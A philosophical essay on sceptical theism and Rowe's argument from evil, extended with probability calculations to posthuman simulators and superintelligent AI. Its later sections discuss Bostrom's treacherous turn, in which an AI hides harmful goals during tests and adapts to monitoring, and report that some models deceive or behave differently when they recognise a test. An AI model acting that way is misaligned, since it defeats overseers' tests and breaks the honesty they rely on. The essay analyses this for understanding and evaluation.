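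Looking harder doesn't help if we can't detect what we are looking for. In *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra and Perrine imagine a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, examines it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to inject a patient with it. No amount of care would let him see a virus with the naked eye. Rowe's diligent search therefore doesn't settle whether some good justifies the fawn's suffering. We also need to know whether we would notice such a good, as we would notice a dog, or miss it, as the doctor would miss a virus.

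Justin McBrayer objected that good evidence can fail Wykstra's test. In his example, Holt has a lottery ticket but doesn't know how many tickets there are. He learns that there are a million and reasonably concludes that he will lose. Yet if his ticket were the winner, there would still be a million tickets, so his evidence would be the same.

Wykstra and Perrine reply that the test is about conditional probability, meaning how likely Holt was to get this evidence if he holds the winning ticket. Suppose, for example, that he began by thinking it equally likely that the lottery had one ticket or a million. If he holds the winning ticket, he is almost certainly in the one-ticket lottery, so he would be very unlikely to learn that there are a million, and his evidence passes the test after all.

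### How much an unsuccessful search proves

Let r be the chance, before we start looking, that a justifying reason exists, and let d be the chance that we would see it if it did. We can fail to see a reason in two ways. Either there is none, which has probability 1 − r, or there is one and we miss it, which has probability r(1 − d). So, if we never imagine a reason that isn't there:

P(no reason, given that we see none) = (1 − r) ÷ ((1 − r) + r(1 − d))

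| Chance beforehand that a reason exists | No reason, if d = 0.9 | No reason, if d = 0.5 | No reason, if d = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| r = 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 51% |
| r = 0.9 | 53% | 18% | 10% |

Someone who starts with no opinion has an r of 0.5. If she had a 90 per cent chance of seeing any reason that existed, failing to see one should make her 91 per cent confident that there is none. If she had only a 5 per cent chance, she should be only 51 per cent confident. Wykstra said in 1984 that the fawn was not even weak evidence against God, but later admitted that this went too far. Failing to see a reason is some evidence that there is none whenever there was any chance of seeing one.

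In these terms, Wykstra and Perrine hold that seeing no reason can be strong evidence only if d is above 0.5, though a d above 0.5 does not guarantee it. They associate full belief with a probability of about 99 per cent, and reaching that from even odds would require a d of about 0.99.

The estimate of r matters as much as the search. Someone who starts at r = 0.1 is already 90 per cent confident that there is no reason, so she can be that confident after a search that was almost worthless. Rowe's puzzlement about the five days is partly an argument for a low r, since an all-powerful being should rarely have to accept anything so horrible. A believer who is 90 per cent sure that a good God exists must be at least as sure that the fawn's suffering had a reason. Even if she would very probably have seen this reason, failing to see it leaves her close to even odds that there was one. This is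 why Rowe can think that his argument should persuade some people and not others.

### What an infant can tell

CORNEA doesn't settle how likely we would be to see God's reasons. Wykstra argued that we would be unlikely to see them, comparing God's wisdom to an adult's and ours to a one-month-old baby's (quoted in Shields 2021, *Representing the Parent Analogy*). A baby may dimly grasp some of its mother's purposes, but it is not at all likely to grasp most of its parents' purposes in letting it suffer pain. If we stand in the same relation to God, d is very low.

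Rowe accepts that God would know of goods we can't conceive, but denies that these have to be the goods for which God permits suffering. The goods that justify suffering would presumably involve those who suffered, so we should have a fair chance of recognising them once they had come about. Wykstra can place them in an afterlife or at the end of the world, where we could not see them yet. But then he is defending what Rowe calls expanded theism, which adds further religious claims to the claim that God exists. These claims make our failure to see reasons less surprising, but they also make the hypothesis less probable to begin with.

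Wykstra answers that a world made by God would probably be "morally deep", meaning that the goods that justify its suffering would be hard for us to recognise. He reasons that wiser and more capable parents plan further ahead for their children, so God's purposes may lie very far in the future. Bruce Russell asked why a God who cares about us wouldn't want us to know his plan. Trent Dougherty added that the same wisdom and power would enable God to make a world in which people understood what they were suffering for. The comparison with parents supports this objection, since a parent who can plan twenty years ahead can usually also explain things well. Shields agrees that Wykstra hasn't shown a morally deep world to be more likely.

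Some sceptical theists therefore look for a general reason why God would leave particular evils unexplained. John DePoe calls this positive sceptical theism. Shields compares having such a reason to knowing why a football coach draws up plays without knowing the aim of each one. DePoe suggests that evils which seem pointless give people the chance to perform extraordinary acts of love, and Shields suggests that God wants a rightly ordered friendship with us that involves some ignorance on our side. If we had independent support for such a reason, our failure to explain particular evils would not be surprising. But once someone states a reason, we can also criticise it. On DePoe's suggestion, for example, it is hard to see whose act of love the fawn's death made possible if nobody was there.

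Rowe also turned the comparison with parents against Wykstra. A small child in hospital may not understand why his parents have left him with strangers who give him nasty medicine. Loving parents visit him, comfort him and explain what they can, rather than going on holiday and relying on the nurses to look after him. Rowe concludes that "God has been on holiday for centuries," since many people, including victims of the Holocaust, have suffered horribly without any sense that God was with them.

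This seems to me the best of Rowe's replies, because it works even if d is tiny.

A baby can tell whether someone is holding it even though it can't understand an operation. Similarly, we might expect to notice God's comfort even if we are very bad at seeing his reasons. A sceptical theist can reply that God has a hidden reason for his silence too, and Rowe grants that he can't rule this out. He also admits that sceptical theists have "somewhat diminished" his confidence in inferring that there is no reason from our failure to see one. But explaining both the suffering and the silence by hidden reasons requires more assumptions than explaining only the suffering that way.

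### When nobody can estimate the chance

Wykstra claims that we would probably miss God's reasons. Michael Bergmann makes a more cautious claim in four principles, which Danaher condenses into one: we have no good reason to think that the possible goods and evils we know of, or the connections we know of between them, are representative of all that there are. Rowe infers that no reason would justify the fawn's suffering because every reason people have examined so far has failed to. On Bergmann's view, Rowe can't generalize from this sample, just as a fisherman whose net has two-inch holes can't infer from his catch that the sea contains no small fish.

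Alston calls his own version the agnostic thesis. After searching his desk carefully, he can conclude that Jones's letter is not on it. But he knows no quantum mechanics, so if a treatise on the subject looks well done to him, he can't conclude that it is. He thinks we are in the same position when we judge whether God could have a reason.

Alston supports this by going through reasons that theologians have proposed. One is that people can make meaningful choices only in a world with regular laws, and that such laws sometimes produce forest fires. An obvious objection is that God could have saved one fawn without making nature unpredictable. He replies that this is true of each individual case, but God could not intervene in all of them. If God makes exceptions only for the worst few per cent, Rowe has to show that the fawn belongs among them, which would require surveying all the suffering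 in the history of the universe. We also don't know which other systems of laws were open to God. We can picture vegetarian animals in place of lions, but we don't know what else would have to change.

Alston also finds a mistake in Rowe's original article that forecasters could easily repeat. Rowe argued that it isn't reasonable to believe that some good justifies the fawn's suffering, and concluded that it is reasonable to believe that none does. This doesn't follow, because sometimes it isn't reasonable to believe either a claim or its denial, such as the claim that it rained on this spot exactly 45,000 years ago.

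Alston asks a great deal of his opponents by requiring them to exclude every live possibility. Someone who claims only that a reason is improbable can leave many possibilities open, as long as their total probability is low. Kraay (2007), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, defends Rowe against Alston, though he too accepts that Rowe's inference needs the assumption that we would probably see a justification if there were one.

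Being unable to estimate d is different from knowing that it is low. If r is 0.5 and d could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that there is no reason could be anything from 50 to 100 per cent. Someone who treats every value of d as equally likely can use the average, 0.5, and arrives at 67 per cent. A stricter sceptic would refuse to average and would have no single figure to offer. But neither of them has gained any evidence that a reason exists. (Critics add that doubt as deep as Bergmann's would spread, for instance to whether God is deceiving us and whether we should prevent suffering ourselves.)

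### From God's reasons to a posthuman's

"I can think of no reason a posthuman would have to allow this" has the same form as the first line of Rowe's argument. The common pessimistic thought "I can think of no reason a superintelligence would have to keep us alive" has that form too. People have suggested several reasons for keeping us alive, such as Van Belle's idea that we might have something irreplaceable. A pessimist who finds all of them inadequate has still examined only the reasons that occurred to humans. The pessimist and the optimist both have to show that they would probably have thought of a good reason if there were one.

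Alston ends his article with six limits on what we can know about God's reasons. They apply unevenly to posthumans:

| Limit on our knowledge | How it applies to posthumans |
| --- | --- |
| We lack data, for instance about the remote future | Fully. We know very little about the problems they will face. |
| Some matters are too complex for us to hold in mind | Fully |
| We don't know what is ultimately possible | Less. Posthumans would also be short of time, energy and knowledge, and we understand how such shortages can justify a harm. |
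| There may be possibilities that nobody has thought of | Fully |
| There may be kinds of value that we don't know | With care. If posthumans value something that we don't, their values may simply be different from ours. |
| We are bad at judging large, complicated wholes | Fully, for instance in comparing two simulated histories |

The difference in power affects both r and d. An all-powerful God would need to permit an evil only if some good was impossible without it. Posthumans might need to permit one because the alternative would take a thousand years, or because they hadn't discovered any alternative. Such justifications are common in ordinary life, so r should be higher for posthumans than for God. Because they are familiar, we are also more likely to think of them, as Facal did with his pandemic simulation.

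Other reasons might depend on physics we have not discovered or on dangers we have never met, and we would probably miss those, so it helps to estimate familiar and unfamiliar reasons separately. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that posthumans would have a good reason of a familiar kind, which she would spot nine times in ten. She gives a 20 per cent chance that they would have one of an unfamiliar kind, which she would spot one time in twenty, and a 50 per cent chance that they would have none. If she thinks hard and finds nothing, she should be about 69 per cent confident that there is no reason. Unfamiliar reasons now account for most of her remaining doubt, so thinking more about familiar ones will hardly reduce it.

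Rowe's point about comfort is weaker against simulators than against God. Researchers who wanted to simulate the Black Death accurately could not appear at bedsides to explain their project, because nobody did so in 1348. This would give them a general reason for silence, the kind DePoe looks for in God's case. But they might still be able to dull the pain of people dying alone, which would change the history very little. Simulators who shared our values would have to justify not doing at least that.

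### Estimating what we would miss

Knowledge of the field greatly affects d. Someone who knows nothing about forestry would be baffled to see rangers set fire to a forest in their care, though the rangers may be burning off dead wood to prevent a larger fire. An experienced forester who saw no reason for the fire would have much better grounds for thinking that there wasn't one. When we judge posthuman projects, we are all closer to the novice than to the forester.

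A forecaster can roughly check d with a method used to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch. The forecaster could ask two groups of people to list separately every reason they can think of for simulating a plague. If one group lists ten reasons, the other lists eight, and six appear on both lists, the total is probably about 13 (10 × 8 ÷ 6). Together the groups have listed 12, so they have probably missed very little. If only one reason appears on both lists, the estimated total is 80 and the groups have found 17.

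The result is too optimistic if some reasons are harder to think of than others, because both groups will tend to list the obvious ones. A reason too strange for any human to think of would appear on neither list. Close agreement between the groups therefore can't establish that d is high, though poor agreement is good evidence that it is low.

### What a believer has that a forecaster lacks

Believers can also reply to Rowe that if a wholly good God permitted the fawn's suffering, he had a reason. Whatever supports their belief in God therefore also supports their belief that there was a reason. Alston likewise argues that religious experience, a philosophical argument or a revelation might justify someone in denying that the suffering was pointless, even if she had no idea what the point was. Hume's Philo allowed much the same to a visitor who already had proof that the architect was good.

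Forecasters can't argue this way about posthumans, because they are trying to predict what posthumans will permit and have not yet seen them permit anything. (That changes if we are living in one of their simulations.) Evidence that posthumans are good supports only the claim that they wouldn't simulate a plague without a reason. It doesn't make it more likely that they would have a reason. Forecasters still have to estimate r and d from what they know about plagues, simulations and the problems posthumans might face.

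The forecaster also has to show that posthumans would be good, whereas the sceptical theist takes God's goodness for granted. In a summary of his article, published by the think tank IEET, Danaher calls this the major difference between God and a superintelligent machine. Suppose the forecaster thinks it 60 per cent likely that posthumans would share our values, and then proves that nothing could justify simulating the Black Death. Her proof rules out the simulation only if they share our values. There is a 40 per cent chance that they don't, and then they might run it without any justification we would accept.

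Danaher finds a mirror image of Rowe's inference in debates about how to test AI. Engineers might see a powerful system behave well many times in a sealed, simulated environment and conclude that it is benevolent. Bostrom objects that a system with harmful goals could behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn. Sceptical theists object to Rowe in a similar way when they say that apparent evil may have a purpose.

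The same formula applies if r is the prior chance that the system has harmful goals and d is the chance that the tests would reveal them. With r = 0.2 and d = 0.9, a clean record raises the probability that the system is safe from 80 to about 98 per cent. If a system with harmful goals could hide them nine times in ten, so that d = 0.1, a clean record raises it only to about 82 per cent. Engineers can try to increase d, for example by monitoring a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Bostrom warns that a clever enough system might expect to be monitored and adjust its thinking accordingly.

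## Counting the cost of calling a greater mind unknowable

Sceptical theists answer the argument from evil by saying that we know little of God's reasons. Critics reply that the same ignorance would undermine many beliefs that sceptical theists want to keep, including that they should help a child in danger and that God exists. Anyone who calls a superintelligence unfathomable faces a similar problem.

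### Whether to untie the child

Danaher describes a walker in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost anyone would untie the child and call an ambulance. But suppose the walker is a sceptical theist. She believes that if God lets the child die, some good justifies it, and that she shouldn't expect to know what that good is. For all she knows, untying the child would prevent that good. Philosophers call this the moral paralysis objection to sceptical theism.

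Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* (2003), argue that everyday moral reasoning contains the same step as Rowe's argument about the fawn. The walker reasons roughly like this:

1. I have a reason to untie the child.
2. I have found no reason not to.
3. So there is no reason not to.
4. So I should untie the child.

She derives the third line from the second by a noseeum inference. They argue that if our ignorance of possible goods blocks this inference about God's reasons, it also blocks it about our own.

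Almeida and Oppy accept that a sceptical theist can think murder wrong and see a reason to prevent it, but they argue that she can't get from that reason to a decision. They compare her to someone choosing whether to eat Weetbix for breakfast. The choice might decide the next election, through connections that a cleverer creature would find obvious. Most of us consider the probability of this negligible and ignore it, but someone who refused to estimate that probability would have no better way to choose than tossing a coin.

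According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann and Michael Rea reply that believers think God has commanded them to prevent suffering, so they can act without knowing every good at stake. Almeida and Oppy had anticipated this reply. Sceptical theism was meant to defeat the argument from evil by appealing only to human ignorance, and a believer who relies on commands also relies on revelation. But Almeida and Oppy report in *Reply to Bergmann and Rea* that Bergmann and Rea also deny that sceptical theism in itself undermines ordinary moral practice.

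Daniel Howard-Snyder supports that denial with a dilemma. If our duties depend on all the consequences of our acts, then nobody knows their duties, whether or not they are sceptical theists. If our duties depend only on what we can find out, sceptical theists can know theirs as well as anyone. Tomaszewski (2017), in *A Geachian Cure for Morally Paralyzed Skeptical Theists*, looks for a solution in Peter Geach's view that "good" always means good as a thing of some kind, so that a good knife is good as a knife and a good nurse is good as a nurse. We might then be able to know what makes a human act good even if we can't know God's reasons. This may solve the walker's problem, but the more God's standard differs from ours, the less a believer can expect from God's goodness.

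A little arithmetic shows how the walker could be sure of what to do while having almost no idea what God would do. Let K be the value, as far as she can see, of untying the child. Let U be the value of everything she has missed, counted as positive when it favours leaving the child tied. If she has no reason to think that what she has missed favours either side, the average value of U is zero, and untying the child has an expected gain of K. But a mind that knew U would leave the child tied whenever U was greater than K. If U follows a normal curve with standard deviation s, the chance of this is

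P(U > K) = Φ(−K ÷ s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

| How much the walker may be missing | Chance that leaving the child tied is really best | What she should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s = K ÷ 2 | 2% | Untie the child |
| s = K | 16% | Untie the child |
| s = 10K | 46% | Untie the child |

Almeida and Oppy think she can decide only by treating the chance of missed goods as negligible, but it is enough for the possibilities on each side to balance. This does require her to assign them probabilities, which some sceptical theists refuse to do. The objection therefore works much better against people who say we can't estimate what we are missing than against people who say we may be missing a lot.

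### The doctor nobody understands

A sceptical theist may have trouble claiming that the possibilities balance, because she believes that God permits nothing terrible without a reason. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen makes this objection using the example of an alien doctor. Suppose, similarly, that a villager who knows nothing of surgery sees a stranger cutting into a screaming patient. If the villager is convinced that the stranger is an excellent doctor, he has no obvious duty to seize the knife.

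Rea objects that the comparison is unfair to sceptical theists, but Luke Tucker argues in *Reconsidering the Alien Doctor Analogy* (2023) that it is too kind to them. Tucker says that whenever they could prevent an apparently pointless evil, they should accept a "God-Knows-Best Argument" for not intervening. On this argument, God knows whether the evil serves a greater good and is letting it happen, so a believer who stops it is overruling someone who knows better.

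One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Anderson, is that God may have a reason to leave the outcome to us without having any reason to want the evil itself. A parent may let her daughter neglect her homework so that the girl learns responsibility, and still hope that she does it. Likewise, God might leave the rescue to the walker and want her to carry it out. He permits her to untie the child as well as to leave the child tied, so his permission gives her no reason to choose one over the other. This seems a good answer to Tucker, though it doesn't help with the fawn, which nobody was there to rescue.

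The corresponding argument about machines is harder to answer, because a machine in charge of something causes events as well as permitting them. Suppose a superintelligence running a hospital withdraws the drug that is keeping a patient alive. A nurse who is convinced that it is good, and that its reasons are beyond her, will not interfere. If she is wrong about its goodness, nothing it does will show her the mistake. Similarly, a hopeful forecaster who explains every apparent cruelty by hidden reasons has no way to notice if the forecast is false.

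### When God's word might be a useful lie

God's commands help the walker only if God tells the truth. In 2010 the philosopher Erik Wielenberg argued that sceptical theists can't take this for granted. Stephen Law summarises the argument in a later defence, *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed*. If our failure to see a reason for God to permit an evil doesn't show that he has none, then our failure to see a reason for him to lie doesn't show that he has none either.

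Sceptical theists can reply that we don't have to rule out deception before we trust anything. On some theories of knowledge, we may believe our eyes until we get evidence that they are misleading us. This reply works well enough for beliefs about trees and tables, but less well for beliefs about eternal life, which many believers think they know about only because God has promised it.

Francis Jonbäck responds to a wider version of the objection, according to which a sceptical theist shouldn't be surprised if God deceives her about nearly everything. He proposes restricting sceptical theism and defends this by interpreting theism more narrowly and appealing to common sense. It is common sense that we aren't living in a divine illusion. But if the narrower theism includes the claim that God is honest, it assumes more than God's existence, and the extra assumption needs support.

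In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) now thinks he blamed the wrong view. He accepts that sceptical theism can be quite modest, since it need only say that God may have reasons we can't see. The trouble comes from how much evil we can't explain. If we understood why God permitted everything except the fawn's death, we could reasonably assume he had a good reason for that as well. Because we can't explain a vast number of evils, Wielenberg argues, a theist should accept what he calls opaque theism, the view that we have little understanding of why God does most of what he does.

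Wielenberg combines this with the claim that God has deceived people before. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus describes the end of the age and tells his disciples that it will all happen before their generation passes away. That generation did pass away, so many Christians have looked for less natural readings. Wielenberg argues that once we accept that God sometimes deceives people for good reasons, we can keep the natural reading and treat what Jesus said about the timing as a deception. He borrows an example from Tess Dewhurst to show why a record of deception matters. A customer may normally presume that the waiter hasn't poisoned her coffee, but not if he has poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons she can't work out.

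Wielenberg's argument requires both that we can't understand God's reasons and that God has deceived people before. If we understood his reasons, we could check whether the reason for an earlier deception applied again, and if he had never deceived anyone, we might trust his record without understanding him. A Christian who rejects Wielenberg's reading of the Bible can therefore resist the conclusion that God's promises about the future give us no knowledge.

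His two conditions also help us judge what an AI says. We often can't tell why a model gave an answer, and researchers have caught some models deceiving people in experiments. Developers can try to make a model's reasons easier to see, or they can build a record of its honesty. The record is most valuable when it includes cases where a lie would have helped the model and someone could have discovered it.

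### What no evidence could then show

Bergmann and Peter van Inwagen go further than saying that we would probably miss God's reasons. They hold that we can't assign any probability to the evils we observe on the assumption that God exists. If so, we can't say that these evils count against him. Climenhaga, in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts* (2025), argues that anyone who accepts this should be agnostic about God. His argument starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

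odds of God after evil = odds before × P(evil if God exists) ÷ P(evil if God does not exist)

In his example, we begin 90 per cent confident that God exists. The evils we see have a probability of 10 per cent if God doesn't exist and only 0.1 per cent if he does, so learning of them should reduce our confidence to about 8 per cent. A sceptical theist may object that nobody can know the 0.1 per cent figure. But if that figure could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the probability that God exists could be anything from 0 to about 99 per cent, and she can't say where in that range it lies.

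Further evidence doesn't solve her problem, because it multiplies the odds and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The bottom of the range stays at zero. Climenhaga imagines praying for a sign and seeing the stars rearrange to spell out the Nicene Creed. That would surely make God's existence probable, but a strict sceptical theist couldn't say so.

She might reply that we often know one probability without knowing others that are mathematically tied to it. For example, we know that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads on the next toss, but few of us know the chance that it will land heads and then do so on exactly 53 of the following 100 tosses. Climenhaga answers that we can see the chance for the next toss directly because it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. But God, if he exists, is part of the explanation of what the world is like, so we have to work out the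 probability that he exists from how well his existence predicts the world.

He also denies that his argument lets every small uncertainty undermine a person's view of God. Someone may have no idea how likely they were to tie their left shoe first this morning. But they are sure that this was equally likely whether or not God exists, so the two probabilities cancel and their view of God stays the same. A strict sceptical theist can't make the same move with evil, because she claims to have no idea whether God's existence makes evil more or less likely.

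Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, accepts Climenhaga's argument and considers a compromise on which we can't say how probable any single evil is if God exists, but can say how probable all of them are together. Simek replies that the probability of the whole collection normally depends on the probabilities of its members. He allows for exceptions, such as particles in a liquid. Each particle moves too randomly for anyone to predict its path, but physicists can predict how a large number will spread. However, physicists have independent information about how such particles behave as a group. A sceptical theist would need similar information about why God permits so much evil, and she says she can't see his reasons.

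Climenhaga leaves her the milder claim that ignorance of God's reasons should make the evils less surprising than they first seem. In his example, raising the probability of the evils if God exists from 0.1 to 2 per cent would raise the probability of God from about 8 to 64 per cent. But she has to argue for the higher figure, and she can't do that by saying that nobody knows.

The same reasoning applies to machines. If nobody can say how a kind superintelligence would behave, we can't tell whether a superintelligence is kind by watching it. Someone who fears superintelligence because its goals are unknowable also can't treat a threatening act as evidence of bad motives, since a kind superintelligence might be just as likely to do it.

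### The watchmaker and the panda

The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a related difficulty for the design argument, which infers an intelligent designer from the intricate structure of living things. We can infer a watchmaker from a watch because we know a lot about what people want and can make. To infer a designer from the human eye in the same way, we would have to know that a designer would probably want creatures to have eyes like ours. Sober insists on independent evidence for this. We can't infer from the eye that the designer wanted eyes, and then count the eye as a successful prediction.

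He applies the rule to critics of design too. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a sensible designer would not have produced the panda's thumb, an enlarged wrist bone that works rather clumsily. To say this, Gould had to assume something about what a designer would want. If we know nothing about a designer's aims, we can't tell from either the excellent eye or the clumsy thumb whether a designer existed.

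Suppose two people wonder whether posthumans are simulating our world. One thinks that music and friendship are signs of kind simulators, and the other agrees with Facal that so much suffering makes simulators unlikely. Both rely on a view of what simulators would want. Facal at least gives an independent argument for his view, which is that cooperative civilisations tend to become benevolent. The argument is weak, but someone who rejects it because posthuman aims are unknowable should also stop treating music and friendship as signs of kindness.

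### Danaher's comparison

Claims about AI can lead to a similar loss of evidence, as Danaher argued in 2015. He begins with Bostrom's case for alarm, which combines the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, and the premise that the first superintelligence might gain enough of an advantage to control the future.

When critics suggest testing a system before releasing it, Bostrom answers with the treacherous turn, the possibility that its good behaviour is a pretence. Danaher matches the steps of this exchange with those of the argument over evil:

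| Step | The argument over evil | The argument over AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The belief under attack | A good God exists | A superintelligence could be a catastrophe |
| The awkward evidence | Many evils look pointless | The system behaves well in every test |
| The critic's inference | They probably are pointless | The system probably is benevolent |
| The defender's answer | God knows of goods that we can't see | The system may be following a plan that we can't see |

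Danaher admits three differences. God has the greatest possible knowledge and power, whereas a superintelligence only has much more than we do. God is usually supposed to have created the whole universe, so everything in it is some evidence of his intentions, which isn't true of a machine. Finally, sceptical theists resist an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom resists one from apparent good. Danaher thinks the analogy holds despite these differences.

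Danaher doubts that Bostrom would accept any amount of good behaviour as proof of safety, because Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several safeguards and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. A system might conceal its abilities as well as its goals, so even poor performance would not be reassuring. Danaher suggests that on this view Google's self-driving car, or IBM's question-answering system Watson, might already be dangerously intelligent and waiting for people to rely on it.

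Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. The first is that the treacherous turn is absurd, because engineers have always judged machines by how they perform, with reasonable success, and an idea that rules this out needs revising. He compares it to Hume's argument that no number of past sunrises can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. We can appreciate Hume's logic and still plan for tomorrow. On this view, AI may still be risky, but careful testing remains a good way to find out.

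The second conclusion is that we should be far more cautious than Bostrom is. The scenarios may seem outlandish only because we are used to what beings like us can do. In that case, Danaher writes, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn. Promised benefits would not justify continuing, because we couldn't tell whether a system that was helping us now would prove harmful in the long run. He thinks the difference over creation favours this conclusion, because a believer can learn about God from a whole universe, while engineers can learn about a system only from what it does in an artificial test.

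Danaher doesn't choose between the two. He asks participants in the debate to settle how likely a scenario must be before it should affect what we do.

### A suspect with a motive

It matters a great deal whether the treacherous turn is merely possible or something we should expect. Bostrom gives a specific reason to distrust the tests, whereas Hume gives none to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. A system that wants something we would prevent, and knows that we are watching, will do better by behaving well until we can't stop it. People also discount good behaviour when they know of such a motive. For example, a bank doesn't take a cashier's honesty on camera as proof that he would be honest with the keys to the vault.

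This weakens the charge of absurdity, because the motive exists only in a system that has lasting goals, can plan, and understands something of its situation. We can keep judging lifts and dishwashers by how they perform. It also weakens the case for shutting everything down, because it makes good behaviour poor evidence that a system's goals are harmless without showing that they are harmful.

Bad behaviour is often better evidence of a system's goals than good behaviour, because a system with good goals usually has no motive to look dangerous. Suppose again that a system has a 20 per cent chance of having harmful goals, which it would hide from the tests nine times in ten. Passing the tests hardly makes it more likely to be safe. A single failure raises the chance of harmful goals to about 96 per cent if a safe system would fail only once in a thousand times, but to only about 33 per cent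 if safe systems fail 5 per cent of the time through clumsiness. Sceptical theism allows no comparable evidence against God's goodness, because it holds that even the most terrible events may have hidden reasons.

Engineers can also examine an AI in ways that nobody can examine God. They can copy it, give the copies the same choice a thousand times, and vary who each copy believes is watching. They can study its internal activity. To test these methods, they can train a system to have a harmful goal and see how often inspectors who don't know about the goal discover it. A goal planted this way may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so these tests probably overestimate how well the methods work.

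Engineers can also retrain a system they catch misbehaving, but the training may remove only the signs of a bad motive, not the motive itself. They would lose this advantage if the system became able to refuse examination. Until then, they can partly investigate its motives empirically, whereas a sceptical theist has no comparable way to investigate God's reasons.

Simulators would be more like God than like a laboratory AI. We couldn't copy or retrain them. They would have made everything we observe, so Danaher's second difference would not apply to them.

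Both of his examples now look like weak suspects. Google's self-driving project became Waymo, whose cars carry paying passengers without a driver. IBM promoted Watson as an assistant for doctors, but it disappointed hospitals, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. Watson could do less than IBM had promised, and nobody found a hidden intelligence in it.

The worry has become more reasonable since 2015. Watson answered questions and had no long-range goals to protect, so it would be odd to suspect it of waiting for a chance to behave differently. Many AI systems now carry out long tasks as agents, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers therefore have good reason to investigate whether a current system would behave as well outside a test as in one.

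### Asking a machine about the fawn

AI may not free us from the limits of human understanding on which sceptical theism depends. A machine that could trace all the effects of a forest fire might reveal whether the fawn's death prevented something worse. But a machine able to follow the causal history of the world would probably be as opaque to us as that history is, which would leave us with two alien minds to understand, the machine's and God's.

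Opacity alone may not rule out trusting the machine, because we can trust an instrument we don't understand if it has a good record. If the machine predicted epidemics and earthquakes correctly for fifty years, we would have reason to believe its next prediction. But we couldn't check its claims about the fawn this way. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the fire had gone out, and no record of predictions could show that the machine was right about which goods are worth five days of agony.

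Even a correct answer might not give sufferers what they need. A mother whose child has died of plague may want to understand why God let it happen, as one person understands another. A machine's assurance that some greater good required the death would not give her that understanding. If God is inscrutable to every finite mind, our posthuman descendants could not have it either. But if posthuman simulators were responsible, they might be able to explain themselves easily. They might say, for example, that they were studying how plagues spread, and the mother could understand that without forgiving them.

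## Working through an example with numbers: would posthumans simulate a world that suffers?

If posthumans would never simulate people who suffer, then we don't live in one of their simulations, because people in our world suffer. What we predict about posthumans therefore affects how likely we should think it is that we live in a simulation, and we can estimate by how much.

The simulation argument makes this more than a curiosity. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a draft of the paper he published in 2003, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

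- Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a posthuman stage.
- Hardly any posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take at most about 10<sup>35</sup> operations. The computer would therefore need at most about a ten-millionth of a second. The programmers could leave out whatever nobody observes, such as the fine structure of the inside of the Earth. Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious, which some philosophers dispute.

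Let p be the share of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, w the share of those that choose to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. Every civilisation also lives through its own history once. If the histories contain about the same number of people, the share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

pwN ÷ (pwN + 1)

N could be enormous, so this share is close to 1 unless p or w is tiny. Posthuman kindness would lower this share by making w tiny.

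Bostrom spends only a few sentences on the possibility that all advanced civilisations come to see ancestor simulations as unethical because of the suffering inside them. He replies that creating a human race isn't clearly wrong, since we tend to think humanity's existence is very valuable. He adds that moral agreement wouldn't be enough to prevent simulations, because each civilisation would also have to stop any members who wanted to run one anyway.

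### Recreating Auschwitz

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, discusses the argument in HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to his critics. He thinks "running an ancestor simulation" sounds plausible only because the phrase is bland. A faithful simulation of the twentieth century would include the Holocaust, so he asks whether our descendants are likely to recreate Auschwitz. Because copying a simulation would take few resources, they might recreate it a huge number of times. He writes that someone who announced a comparable plan today would be "locked up, not given a research grant".

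The new description should trouble anyone who cares about simulated people, but a simulator who didn't care could accept all of it and still run the simulation. So the description isn't evidence that posthumans would care.

Pearce has a better answer to Bostrom's point about the value of humanity. Unless posthumans have infinite computing power, every simulation they run takes the place of another. They could use the same computers to simulate paradises, so they would need a reason to choose our history instead. People can be glad that humanity exists without thinking it is the best thing to create. Pearce points out that we try to cure or care for people with genetic diseases but don't set out to create more people who have them, and that nobody would choose to recreate their last toothache. He suspects that our satisfaction with life as it is comes partly from status quo bias.

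This argument is strong for simulators who want to create good lives but weaker for those who want to learn something, because a historian couldn't learn how the Black Death spread by simulating a paradise. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, thinks the obvious motives are the ones people already have for running simulations, such as science, engineering and prediction.

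Pearce asks why researchers would need anyone to suffer, when they could simulate their ancestors' behaviour as we simulate the weather. Facal made a similar suggestion about the pandemic simulation. But if any sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain is conscious, as Bostrom assumes, then researchers can't simulate peasants with perfect accuracy without making them conscious. To avoid that, they would have to use cruder simulations, and whether they would depends on how much they cared about the peasants and how much accuracy they needed.

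Pearce also expects our descendants to have more empathy, because he regards a failure to understand what others feel as an intellectual limitation. He finds it "inconceivable" that they would create experiences like being burned alive as a witch if they had any idea what those experiences are like. But understanding suffering, like knowing what is right, doesn't necessarily stop anyone from causing it. For example, a skilled interrogator may understand his prisoner's fear very well and use it.

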